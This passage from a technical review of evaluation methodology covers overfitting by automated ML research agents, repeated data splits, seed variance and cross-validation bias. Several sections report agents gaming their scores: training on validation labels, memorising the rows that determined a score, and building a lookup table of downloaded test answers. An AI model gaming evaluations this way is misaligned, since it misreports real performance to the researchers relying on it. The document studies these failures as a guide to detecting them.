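| Self-reported evaluation | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 15.0 | 19.7 |

These figures come from the results table in *AIRA2*. In the text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report smaller gains, 13.0 and 18.4 points, without explaining the discrepancy. The standard errors of the four means are between 3.4 and 4.3 points, so the gains are hard to attribute to chance in either version. The half-point fall between 24 and 72 hours under self-reporting could easily be due to chance, and the share of runs that won a medal rose by a point over the same period. Performance stalled under self-reporting, but there is only weak evidence here that it got worse.

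Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent evaluation caused the overfitting in earlier work, and that the agents had not memorised their data. Their main evidence is that, under the new protocol, test performance kept improving as the search went on when the submission was chosen by its search score, and choosing it on the untouched selection data was only marginally better. If the agent had fitted peculiarities of the search data, choosing by search score should have become a bad rule as the search continued.

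That is good evidence against severe overfitting to the search data. It also means that the separate selection data can't account for much of the 15-point gain. The gain must come mostly from the other changes, and the experiment made those together: a separate program computed the scores, every candidate faced the same examples, and the agent couldn't see the labels. (The new protocol also withheld a fifth of the labelled data from training, which should have counted against it.)

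Changing the splits may have mattered less than letting agents compute their own scores. Nagler and colleagues found that drawing new folds for each configuration makes almost no difference under k-fold cross-validation, which these agents often use. But an agent that chooses how to compute its scores might use cross-validation for one program and a small holdout for the next, and those scores are much harder to compare.

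Self-reported scores can also be wrong because of bugs. In one competition, an agent had to predict which of two chatbots a user preferred, or whether the user called it a tie. Its code stored the true outcomes as text but passed the scoring function a list of numbers. The function then returned a loss of 0.0, the best possible value, whatever the predictions were. A search that ranks programs by this score will keep this one as its top result, because no other program can beat it. Averaging over more splits wouldn't help, because the error is the same on all of them.

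The "noise" explanation does not rule out selection bias either. If an agent submits a program because it scored well on a lucky split, that is the winner's curse, even if no model memorised anything. The new protocol still used the selection data to choose the winner, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues needed the competition's own test set to measure performance.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

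Bertran and colleagues proposed that successful strategies have short descriptions. They tested this idea on agents that could read validation scores but not the validation examples.

Agents searched for models on eight datasets, including census records, gene activity, images and text. Each time an agent reached a new best validation score, a second agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent then had to build the model from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation set or the first agent's code. A slightly longer summary, for a task about the sentiment of film reviews, named a pretrained model, its optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and little else.

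The fresh agents matched the original agent on 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Without a summary, fresh agents only did about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

However, a fresh agent counted as matching if its validation score was no more than 5% worse in relative terms. At 94% accuracy, that allows a shortfall of 4.7 points, which is larger than many of the biases in earlier sections. The validation and holdout scores are more direct evidence, and they stayed close together on all eight datasets, even though some searches ran for several hundred rounds. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples.

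Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, ran a similar check on 31 tabular tasks. They compared the program an agent had selected with fresh programs that implemented the same idea. The selected program scored about 0.4 accuracy points higher, so judging the idea by that program would slightly overstate how well the idea works. Much of this advantage may come from very few tasks. In one analysis restricted to faithful implementations, dropping a single task reduced the advantage from 0.33 points to 0.01.

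### The description-length bound

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agent even less information, telling it after each submission only whether the model had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of the Ladder's rule. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well on the holdout data as agents that saw full scores.

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to prove a limit on overfitting. For given training data and random choices, each possible string of yes and no answers leads the agent to one particular model. As in the proof for the Ladder, the number of possible models, $M$, then takes the place of $K$ in the bound for classifiers fixed in advance. With $n$ validation examples, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

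$$|s - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $s$ is its validation accuracy and $p$ its true accuracy.

It remains to count the models. The first submission always counts as an improvement. If the agent makes at most $T$ submissions, the other $j-1$ improvements needed to reach the $j$-th can fall anywhere among the remaining $T-1$ submissions. The number of possible models at that point is therefore at most

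$$M_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

Suppose the agent is scored on 5,000 validation examples, may make 50 submissions, and stops after seven improvements. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% chance of error equally among the seven. The bound rises only from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement, when there is one possible model, to 4.7 points at the seventh, when there are about 14 million.

With full scores, each answer could take 5,001 values instead of two, and the same argument would give a bound of about 20 points. The agents that saw full scores overfit far less than that. The bound is for the worst case, and an agent doesn't normally use the last decimal of a score to work out individual labels.

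A version of the bound designed for accuracies far from 50% is tighter. On CIFAR-10, where the final model scored 94%, it puts the true accuracy between 2.5 points below and 2.0 points above the validation score. Across the five classification datasets, the gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within the limits. Because the bound holds for every improvement at once, it can show that a later model has higher true accuracy than an earlier one, provided their intervals don't overlap.

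The guarantee for the 32-token summaries is much weaker. With 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it allows an error of about 20 points, because it counts every possible string of 32 tokens, including gibberish. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose. The guarantee also covers only the model that the fresh agent builds, so the original agent's model could still have overfitted, although a close match between the two models makes that less likely.

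Both guarantees assume that the agent has no other information about the validation data. This assumption could fail if the language model was trained on those examples.

### Direct access to validation examples

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the agents the validation examples and labels, and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result.

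The agents had trained on the validation examples. This is leakage, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent merely reads many scores. Bertran and colleagues also made overfitting easier on several tasks. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and gave 10% of the images wrong labels.

When fresh agents rebuilt the models from 128-token summaries, they fell clearly short of the original validation result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. Rebuilding a model from a brief description could serve as a check for this kind of cheating, though the experiment provides less evidence about milder overfitting.

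Some agents cheat without such encouragement. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two leading agents that wrote software to process recordings of Quran recitation. One kept its program general even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the rows that determined its score. The second agent stopped memorising once a paragraph in the instructions disclosed that there was a held-out split.

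Hiding the test labels doesn't help if the answers are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent on 20 research tasks outside MLE-bench, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems in five of the 11. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a lookup table of the test answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78.

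### Small validation sets

An agent that sees only scores can still overfit if those scores come from few examples. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tested this with language models that rewrote their own instructions for question-sorting, banking and arithmetic tasks. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system kept the best if it beat the current version on a fixed selection set.

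An instruction's gap is its selection score minus its accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The table shows the current instruction's gap after 11 to 20 rounds, relative to the starting instruction's gap.

| Questions in the selection set | Inflation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 1.7 |

Quadrupling the validation set from 16 to 64 questions roughly halved the inflation, in line with the square-root rule, and quadrupling it again cut the inflation by more than half. With 16 validation questions, the validation scores of two widely used prompt-optimisation tools also overstated the gain, by 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2.

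*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an extreme case of overfitting. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could check its methods against only six models. Over 34 attempts, the average error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model is too few to tell whether the method got slightly worse, but the roughly 200-fold improvement on the six models clearly didn't carry over to the seventh.

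### Checking an agent's gains

One common safeguard is to make it harder for a lucky candidate to become the new leader. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system that first estimates the standard deviation of the score across repeated runs of the same code. If a candidate's improvement is less than twice that standard deviation, the system reruns it with a new seed and accepts it only if it beats the leader again. The rerun catches lucky seeds but not candidates that happen to suit the validation examples, because it uses the same examples.

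The system needs new examples to measure its improvement without bias. In the experiments with self-written instructions, scoring the starting and current versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so 64 questions are too few to measure a small improvement.

Systems that improve research agents need one set of data for the agent's work on its tasks and another for choosing between versions of the agent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another. The agent being rewritten had access only to public scores while it worked on its tasks. The outer search accepted a rewrite only if it raised the average score on private data. Over eight days, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the private score rose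 from 0.703 to 0.778.

By then, the private score had itself guided a long search, so Srikanth and colleagues used four outside benchmarks instead to test whether the gains extended beyond the tasks used for selection. The final agent and the one accepted at step 47 both beat the original on all four. But the step 47 agent beat the final one on two of them, despite its lower private score. Srikanth and colleagues expect some reversals like this when a single average covers such varied tasks. Chance may also have contributed, since they ran those two benchmarks with only three seeds per task.

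## How much do results change when the data are split again?

Suppose system A scores 0.4 percentage points higher than system B on a benchmark's official split. Both teams followed protocol B, so neither score is biased, but a different split might have put system B ahead. To check, a researcher can apply protocol C to both systems. In each round, they draw a new split, tune both systems again from scratch, score the selected configuration of each on the same new test set, and record A's score minus B's.

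Say ten new splits give differences of +0.4, −0.3, +0.1, +0.6, −0.5, +0.2, −0.1, +0.3, −0.4 and +0.2 points. A wins six times out of ten, and a fair coin lands heads at least that often about 38% of the time. A's average lead is 0.05 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.36, so the official result was about one standard deviation above average, which is not unusual.

These results give almost no reason to prefer A, but they don't show that the systems are equally good. The usual formula gives the average a standard error of 0.11 points, which is too small because the ten splits reuse the same examples. Either system could still be a few tenths of a point better.

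Subtracting two systems' scores on the same test set removes most of the luck they share. If each system's score has a standard deviation of 1 point across splits and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45 points. If the systems were scored on unrelated test sets, it would be 1.4 points. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) shows this shared luck. The top method's balanced accuracy ranged from 83.8% to 88.9% over five splits, but the methods tended to do well or badly on the same splits, although none came first on all five.

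### Changing only the seed

A cheaper and more common check is to keep the official split and train again with several seeds. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, explain why this can't replace new splits. They divide the error in a test score into two parts. One part comes from which examples happened to land in the test set, and every model trained on that split shares it. The other part changes from one training run to the next. With $m$ seeds, the variance of the average error is

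$$V_{\text{shared}} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{m}.$$

Running more seeds shrinks only the second term. If the learning algorithm involves no randomness, that term is zero and repeating the run gives the same number.

*Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration of how results change with the split. It compared several graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, on assigning papers to subjects in citation data. Most earlier work had used the same fixed splits. The table shows accuracy on those splits and on one other random split of the same size, with standard deviations over repeated training runs.

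| Network | Cora, standard split | Cora, another split | PubMed, standard split | PubMed, another split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 ± 0.8 | 79.0 ± 0.7 | 79.0 ± 0.5 | 69.5 ± 1.0 |
| GAT | 82.8 ± 0.5 | 77.9 ± 0.7 | 77.0 ± 1.3 | 69.5 ± 0.6 |
| MoNet | 82.2 ± 0.7 | 77.9 ± 0.7 | 77.7 ± 0.6 | 70.7 ± 0.5 |

When only the seed changed, GAT scored 82.8% on Cora's standard split, give or take half a point. On the other split it scored 77.9% and lost its lead to GCN. The top-scoring network also changed on PubMed and CiteSeer. One extra split can show that rankings change, but not how often. Shchur and colleagues also averaged over 100 splits of each dataset, and on Cora the three networks' averages were within half a point of each other. The training sets had only 20 labelled papers per subject, so the choice of papers probably mattered more than it would on a larger benchmark.

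Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured the effect of the seed alone. Over 10,000 seeds, a small image classifier averaged 90.02% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range from 89.01% to 90.83%. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of 10,000 would be expected to reach about 90.9%, so the top score was no higher than chance would explain in a search that large. On ImageNet, scores from 50 seeds spanned about half a point, even though all the runs for a given model started from the same pretrained weights. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers often regard gaps of this size as significant.

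Averaging 10,000 runs determines the average accuracy on CIFAR-10's standard test set to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. But the accuracy on new images remains uncertain by two or three tenths of a point, because the test set has only 10,000 images.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found that more than half used seeds in risky ways, such as comparing systems on score distributions produced by varying only the seed.

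### Where the variation comes from

Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of variation in five deep-learning tasks, covering images, text and immunology. They varied each source across 200 training runs while holding the others fixed. To vary the data, they drew each training set from the full dataset with replacement and tested on examples left out of the draw.

Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and changing the order of the training examples had a similar effect. Repeating the hyperparameter search 20 times, with 200 trials each time, produced scores that varied about as much as they did with different initial weights. These variances don't add up to the total, because the sources interact. The overall variation was about as large as the individual improvements researchers had been publishing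 on these tasks.

With 50 configurations per search, the ten-split comparison of A and B takes 1,000 training runs. It would take 120 with a method Bouthillier and colleagues studied, which tunes each system once, keeps that configuration, and then varies everything else, including the split and the seed. In their experiments, 100 repetitions took 21 hours this way and 1,070 hours with a new search each time.

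The cheaper runs all share the luck of a single search, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of runs has correlation $\rho$, then $k$ runs are worth only

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and never more than $1/\rho$. Bouthillier and colleagues found that up to 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were worth at most about two full repetitions. Varying only the data split was worth between two and ten, depending on the task. Varying everything except the tuning was worth between two and 100. It is therefore the best of the cheap options, since it costs no more than changing the seed, but in the worst case it is still a poor substitute for tuning again.

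Reusing the configuration also brings back some of protocol A's bias, because the new test sets contain examples that helped to choose that configuration. Reuse can also cause the opposite bias if the configuration suits the first split better than the later ones. In a comparison between A and B, some of this bias should cancel if both had similar searches.

### The probability that A beats B

An average difference in scores doesn't show how often one system outscores the other. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend estimating $P(A>B)$, the probability that A outscores B in a single repetition. The estimate is the share of repetitions in which A scores higher, which is 0.6 in the invented example.

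To get a confidence interval, one draws ten of the recorded differences at random with replacement, computes A's share of wins, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of these shares runs from 0.3 to 0.9. Bouthillier and colleagues would call A better only if the lower end were above 0.5, which would make noise an unlikely explanation, and the upper end were above 0.75, which would mean the advantage might be large enough to matter. A fails the first condition because its lower end is 0.3.

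They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements in their five tasks. To find how many repetitions are necessary to detect a probability $\gamma$, they use

$$N \ge \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\sqrt{6}\,(\gamma-\tfrac12)}\right)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms, $\beta$ is the rate of missed improvements, and $z_q$ is the point that a standard normal draw falls below with probability $q$. With both rates at 5%, $\gamma = 0.75$ requires 29 repetitions. If A's true probability of winning were 0.6, it would take 181.

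The formula is a little optimistic here, because it comes from a test for two unpaired groups that uses the full ordering of the scores. A one-sided test that only counts wins across 29 independent pairs would detect a probability of 0.75 about 83% of the time, not 95%.

In simulations that Bouthillier and colleagues based on their five tasks, comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements and raised false alarms about 10% of the time. Counting wins over 50 splits missed about 30%, with about 5% false alarms. Comparing averages over the same 50 splits missed about 90%, because the rule required a lead of about two standard deviations of a single run. That is roughly the size of a typical published improvement and far too strict for an average of 50. They note that a t-test avoids this problem by adjusting its threshold to the variance and the sample size.

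The system with the better average score can also lose on most single splits. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 Yelp reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on most single splits, but its average was slightly lower than BERT's because its training occasionally failed badly. BERT came first in only 24% of runs that used a single split, compared with 56% of runs that averaged over 20 splits. Enlarging the single test set didn't help, because the failures came from training.

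XLM-RoBERTa has a lower average score than BERT but a 76% chance of beating it on a single split, so it could pass the 0.75 threshold. Someone who can spot a failed run and train again might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa, while someone who has to train models automatically for thousands of customers might prefer BERT.

### Published rankings on random splits

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tried to run nine programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. Each had been presented as the best of its time on the standard split of Wall Street Journal text. Three wouldn't compile or run properly. The other six ranked in their published order on that split, and every difference was statistically significant.

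Gorman and Bedrick then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits, both with the original Penn Treebank labels and with a slightly smaller version of the data from OntoNotes, which a single annotator had relabelled. The last two columns show how often the second program was significantly better after a correction for running 20 tests.

| Comparison | Second program's lead on the standard split, points | Penn Treebank, out of 20 | OntoNotes, out of 20 |
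|---|---|---|---|
| TnT and Collins | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| Collins and LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS and Stanford | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford and NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J and Flair | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

When Gorman and Bedrick split the Penn Treebank again, most of the ranking of taggers stayed the same. The exception was Stanford's lead over LAPOS, which they attribute to overfitting to the standard split. The size of that lead would not have revealed the problem, because two smaller leads held up in nearly every split.

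Although the difference between Stanford and LAPOS was significant in only one of the 20 Penn Treebank splits, Stanford was probably slightly better on that data, since it scored lower in only two splits. With the OntoNotes labels, it scored lower in 14. The order of the two programs therefore seems to depend on who labelled the text as well as on how one splits it.

Szymański and Gorman (2020) followed this up with a method that combines cross-validation results from several datasets. It estimates the probability that one system is better than another and the probability that they are equivalent for practical purposes.

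### Are random splits too easy?

All six programs did slightly better on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick suggest that this is because they shuffled individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set. Shuffling the sentences spreads such an article over the training and test sets, so the program is trained on the rare words it is later tested on.

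Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that scores from random splits overestimate how well systems perform on new text. On all seven tasks they tested, performance was worse on newly sampled text than under random splits. On one task, spotting swapped words, the system made 81% fewer errors than random guessing when tested with random splits, but only 45% fewer on new books.

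The ranking of models could change too. Under random splits, a word-labelling program avoided 96.2% of a guesser's errors when it had an extra layer that chooses all the labels in a sentence together, and 95.2% without that layer. On text from another news agency, the program did better without the layer, avoiding 93.0% of the errors compared with 92.7%.

Søgaard and colleagues recommend testing on several independently collected datasets. Where that isn't possible, they suggest making the test set unlike the training set, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. They also built adversarial splits, using an approximate search to make the two sets as different as possible. Scores on these splits were the closest overall to performance on new text, but the splits were still too easy on four tasks and too hard on the other three.

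Random splits show how much a result depends on which examples from one source landed in the test set. They can't measure performance on data from another source or year. Adversarial splits don't measure it directly either, because the score depends on how the split is made difficult. *Splytters* (2026) describes a software library with 31 ways of splitting data. On one artificial dataset, the same kind of classifier scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial splits.

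### Patients, sites and time

The right split depends on what will be new when someone uses the model. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for tabular data, illustrates this with two people who have the same card payment records. Alice wants to find undetected past fraud. Her unlabelled payments come from the same period as her labelled ones, so a random split is right for her. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. He should train on earlier payments and test on later ones, because a random split would let his model train on payments made after some of those it is tested on.

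The blood-cell instrument will usually be used on new patients, so all the images from one patient have to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier can score higher by recognising features of that patient's blood. If the company wants to claim that the instrument works in new hospitals, it needs to hold out all the images from some hospitals.

Repeating the wrong kind of split doesn't remove its bias. Baygin and colleagues point out that a model that relies on traces of individual patients will do so on every random split of the images, so the scores can all be too high even when they agree closely.

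The wrong split can also change how models rank. *Beyond IID* compares random splits with grouped splits, which keep related records together, on two datasets. Kendall's tau between the two model rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other. If there were no ties, about a quarter of the model pairs changed order on the first dataset and a fifth on the second.

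*Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (Guo and Ding, 2026) compared random splits with two harder kinds that keep similar molecules together. Small models such as random forests dominated under random splits, while graph networks and pretrained models were more competitive under some of the harder ones. This shift partly reflects selection, because the main results used each neural network's best score on the held-out data during training. When Guo and Ding instead averaged the scores from the last three rounds of training, the neural networks won less often.

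Researchers can also repeat grouped and time-ordered splits, but there are fewer to choose from. With five hospitals, there are only five ways to leave one out. For time-ordered data, *Beyond IID* moves the cut-off date back in steps, each time training on everything before it and testing on a fixed period after it. It discards any split that would leave less than half the data for training.

### Recent measurements

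Fregonara and colleagues ran each model 30 times in their test-tuning experiment, which also provides recent figures for ordinary variation. The table shows the best model on each benchmark. The last column shows how much its score would vary through the choice of test examples alone, calculated with the binomial formula.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over 30 repetitions, points | Expected from the test set alone, points |
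|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 95.4% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 64.6% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| RTE | 509 | 73.6% | 1.88 | 1.95 |
| MRPC | 750 | 86.2% | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 86.2% | 0.93 | 0.82 |

For these models, nearly all the variation comes from the test set, even though the training data, seed and selected configuration also changed. Some weaker models varied more. For example, MobileBERT's scores on RTE had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with an expected 2.1, so differences in training must have contributed.

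Seeds can matter much more when language models train unreliably. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 on RTE over five seeds, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. This is more than twice the figure for RoBERTa in the table above, even though that figure also includes variation from changing the data. One possible reason is that the RoBERTa figure comes from a search over 30 configurations, which discards the runs that fail. Five seeds also give only a rough estimate.

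Most such experiments start from one pretrained model, so they miss any variation that comes from pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) varied the seeds for both stages, with 98 fine-tuning runs across seven pretraining seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the results, so changing only the fine-tuning seed would have shown about a tenth of it.

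*What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026), a study of graph networks, also found that small differences were less stable than larger ones. Near-zero differences changed sign from split to split on two datasets. On a third, one model's advantage of 0.28 to 0.67 ROC-AUC points was positive on all ten splits.

A benchmark with many datasets may need fewer splits of each. *Beyond IID* covers 142 datasets and cites earlier work showing that one split per dataset gives much the same average ranking as all the splits, presumably because lucky and unlucky splits cancel out across datasets. Rankings on individual datasets are less reliable. Compared with one split per dataset, a selection of splits that took about twice as long to run made win rates on individual datasets 2.3 times as stable.

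### How many splits are enough?

Eve and colleagues express the benefit of extra splits as a sample gain. A gain of five means the average over the splits is as precise as a score from one split with five times as many test examples. They measured the gain on artificial data, tissue scans and restaurant reviews, usually holding out a fifth of the data for testing.

The gain can exceed five, even though five test sets of that size can cover the whole dataset. It reached 4.8 after 200 splits for ridge regression, a stable linear method, but 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that uses random features. When models trained on different splits make different mistakes on the same example, testing that example again provides new information.

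The first few splits give some idea of whether to continue. For each pair of splits, one takes the examples that were in both test sets and computes the correlation between the two models' losses on them. The average of these correlations, multiplied by the fraction of data used for testing, is the redundancy $\omega$. The gain from $K$ splits is then roughly

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5 and a fifth of the data for testing, $\omega$ is 0.1. Twenty splits would then give a gain of about 7, and more splits could never raise it above 10. Eve and colleagues suggest checking the redundancy after three to five splits and stopping if it is high. This is a rough guide, because low redundancy doesn't guarantee a large gain. The calculation also doesn't work for metrics such as ROC-AUC that aren't averages over examples.

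### Models that are too expensive to retrain

Gorman and Bedrick needed a computing grid to train the most demanding of their six programs 20 times, and retraining a leading language model for each new split is impractical. Drawing a new split without retraining doesn't work, because the new test set would contain examples from the model's training data. For a model available only through a company's interface, Bouthillier and colleagues note that only the test data can be varied.

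The simplest method is to resample the test examples, which requires no further training. For each pair of models, Guo and Ding drew 1,000 resamples of the held-out predictions, computed the difference in score on each one, and called the difference significant if the middle 95% of these values excluded zero.

Suppose A and B were tested on 1,000 images in the official split. A alone was right on 30 of them and B alone on 26, which gives A its lead of 0.4 points. The difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{30+26}/1000$, or 0.75 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to +1.9. Because this interval includes zero, it would have shown that the lead was unreliable without any new training runs. But a narrow interval would only have shown that this trained copy of A was better than this trained copy of B, since resampling the test set doesn't measure how the models would have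 turned out with other training data. Testing both models on several independent datasets, as Søgaard and colleagues recommend, has the same limit, but it shows whether the lead holds on other kinds of data.

A team that can repeat part of the training can fine-tune several times from one pretrained model, although this doesn't capture the variation from pretraining. It can also measure the noise on a smaller model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times, changing the initial weights and the order of the data, and found a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the loss. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.012, so if a new method lowered the loss by 0.01 in one run, the improvement could easily be due to chance. A much larger model may vary by a different amount, so the small-scale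 figure is only a rough guide to how large an improvement needs to be to stand out from the noise.

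## What does cross-validation estimate, and how certain is the estimate?

A single holdout tests a model on 1,000 of the 10,000 blood-cell images and leaves open how it would have done on the others. In k-fold cross-validation, every image gets a turn as a test image. Suppose the engineers had settled on configuration 31 before they saw any of these images, perhaps because it had worked well on an older instrument. With $k = 10$, they would do the following:

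1. Shuffle the images and deal them into ten folds of 1,000.
2. Set fold 1 aside, train a model under configuration 31 on the other 9,000 images, and compute its accuracy on fold 1.
3. Do the same for each of the other nine folds, training from scratch every time.
4. Average the ten accuracies.

Because the folds are equal in size, the average accuracy is also the share of all 10,000 images that the models labelled correctly. For ROC-AUC, however, averaging the ten folds' values can give a different result from pooling all the predictions into one ranking, because the predictions come from ten different models.

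If the engineers had used the same folds to pick configuration 31, the average would be inflated like any other winning score.

### Smaller training sets

The engineers normally discard the ten models, train an eleventh on all 10,000 images and ship that one. The cross-validation score comes from the discarded models, each trained on only 9,000 images. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, note that the score is an unbiased estimate of average performance at that training size. More data usually helps, so the score tends to slightly underestimate the final model's performance.

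The pessimism matters most when data are scarce. In one of their simulations, Bates and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 100 examples with 20 features. Models trained on all 100 examples had an average true error of 28.7%. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90, gave an estimate of 30.4%, and a single 80/20 split gave 33.3%. (Bates and colleagues describe the opposite bias in their text, but the cross-validated error is higher than the true error throughout their simulation tables.) With 10,000 images, training on 9,000 instead of all of them probably makes little difference.

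Using more folds reduces the pessimistic bias because each model trains on more of the data, from half with two folds to 95% with 20. It also requires more training runs.

### Leaving out one example at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the maximum number of folds, one per example. This almost eliminates the pessimistic bias that comes from training on fewer examples, so researchers with very small datasets often choose it. But it has a different bias, which probably raised Varma and Simon's nested error estimate on pure noise.

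Suppose a dataset has 50 normal and 50 abnormal samples, and a useless classifier always predicts whichever class was more common in its training data. Its true accuracy is 50%. If we leave out a normal sample, the training data contain 49 normal and 50 abnormal samples, so the classifier wrongly predicts "abnormal". The reverse happens if we leave out an abnormal sample, so the classifier's leave-one-out accuracy is 0%.

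Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this distributional bias. Removing an example always shifts the average label of the remaining data away from that example's label, and many learning algorithms pull their predictions towards that average. On random data, where the ROC-AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the algorithm. A model contrived to exploit the shift, by predicting the negative of the average training label, scored a perfect 1.0.

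Their remedy is to drop one more training example, chosen at random from the class opposite the left-out example's. In the example above, every training set then has 49 samples of each class. This brought logistic regression back to about 0.5 on random data. On 49 public datasets, it raised the median ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. Nobody knows the true values for those datasets, but ordinary leave-one-out gave several of them a ROC-AUC of 0, which is implausible for a real classifier. In four reanalyses of medical prediction models, the correction added only 0.005 to 0.021.

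Larger folds weaken the bias, and stratified folds remove it if they all have exactly the same mix of classes. When Austin and colleagues left out five examples at a time, stratification removed the bias if the share of positives was a multiple of 20%, but not if it was 10% or 30%.

### The average over training sets

Cross-validation never tests the eleventh model, and for ordinary linear regression we learn surprisingly little about that model in particular from the score.

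Bates and colleagues studied the case where the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise of constant size. They proved that, for given inputs, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. This is because the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, while the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the observed outcomes and the fitted values), which are independent of the coefficients in this setting.

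Suppose two laboratories measure the same 100 patients, with the same inputs but independent noise in the outcomes. Each fits a regression and cross-validates it. The first laboratory's cross-validation result is no better than the second's as an estimate of the true error of the first laboratory's model.

Write $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}$ for the cross-validated error, $\mathrm{err}(m)$ for the true error of the model fitted to all the data, and $\overline{\mathrm{err}}$ for the average true error of models fitted to new samples of that size. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the expected squared miss is approximately

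$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{err}}-\mathrm{err}(m))^2\big] \approx \big(\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\mathrm{err}}]-\overline{\mathrm{err}}\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{err}}) + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}(m)).$$

The first two terms together are the squared error of the cross-validation score as an estimate of the average error $\overline{\mathrm{err}}$. The third is the squared error added when the score is used to estimate the error of one particular model, because the score doesn't reflect whether chance in training made that model better or worse.

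The proof covers only unpenalised linear regression. In simulations with logistic regression, the score carried only a little information about the particular model, and the same was true when Bates and colleagues added a penalty on large coefficients. With few features and very many examples, models fitted to different samples are so similar that the distinction hardly matters.

Cross-validation therefore suits a researcher comparing methods better than it suits the instrument maker, who can test its own classifier directly under protocol B.

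### Why fold scores are dependent

The errors on the $n$ examples in cross-validation are not independent, although people often treat them as if they were when computing a standard error for the score. Examples in the same fold are tested on the same model, so a poor model affects all their errors. Errors in different folds are also related, because any two of the ten training sets share eight folds, and each fold is test data in one round and training data in the other nine. For example, a batch of badly stained images in fold 3 lowers the score on that fold and also affects the models tested on every other fold.

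Let $e_i$ be the error on example $i$, and let each fold contain $m$ examples. Bengio and Grandvalet show that only three quantities matter: the variance $\sigma^2$ of a single error, the covariance $\omega$ between two errors in the same fold, and the covariance $\gamma$ between two errors in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation score is

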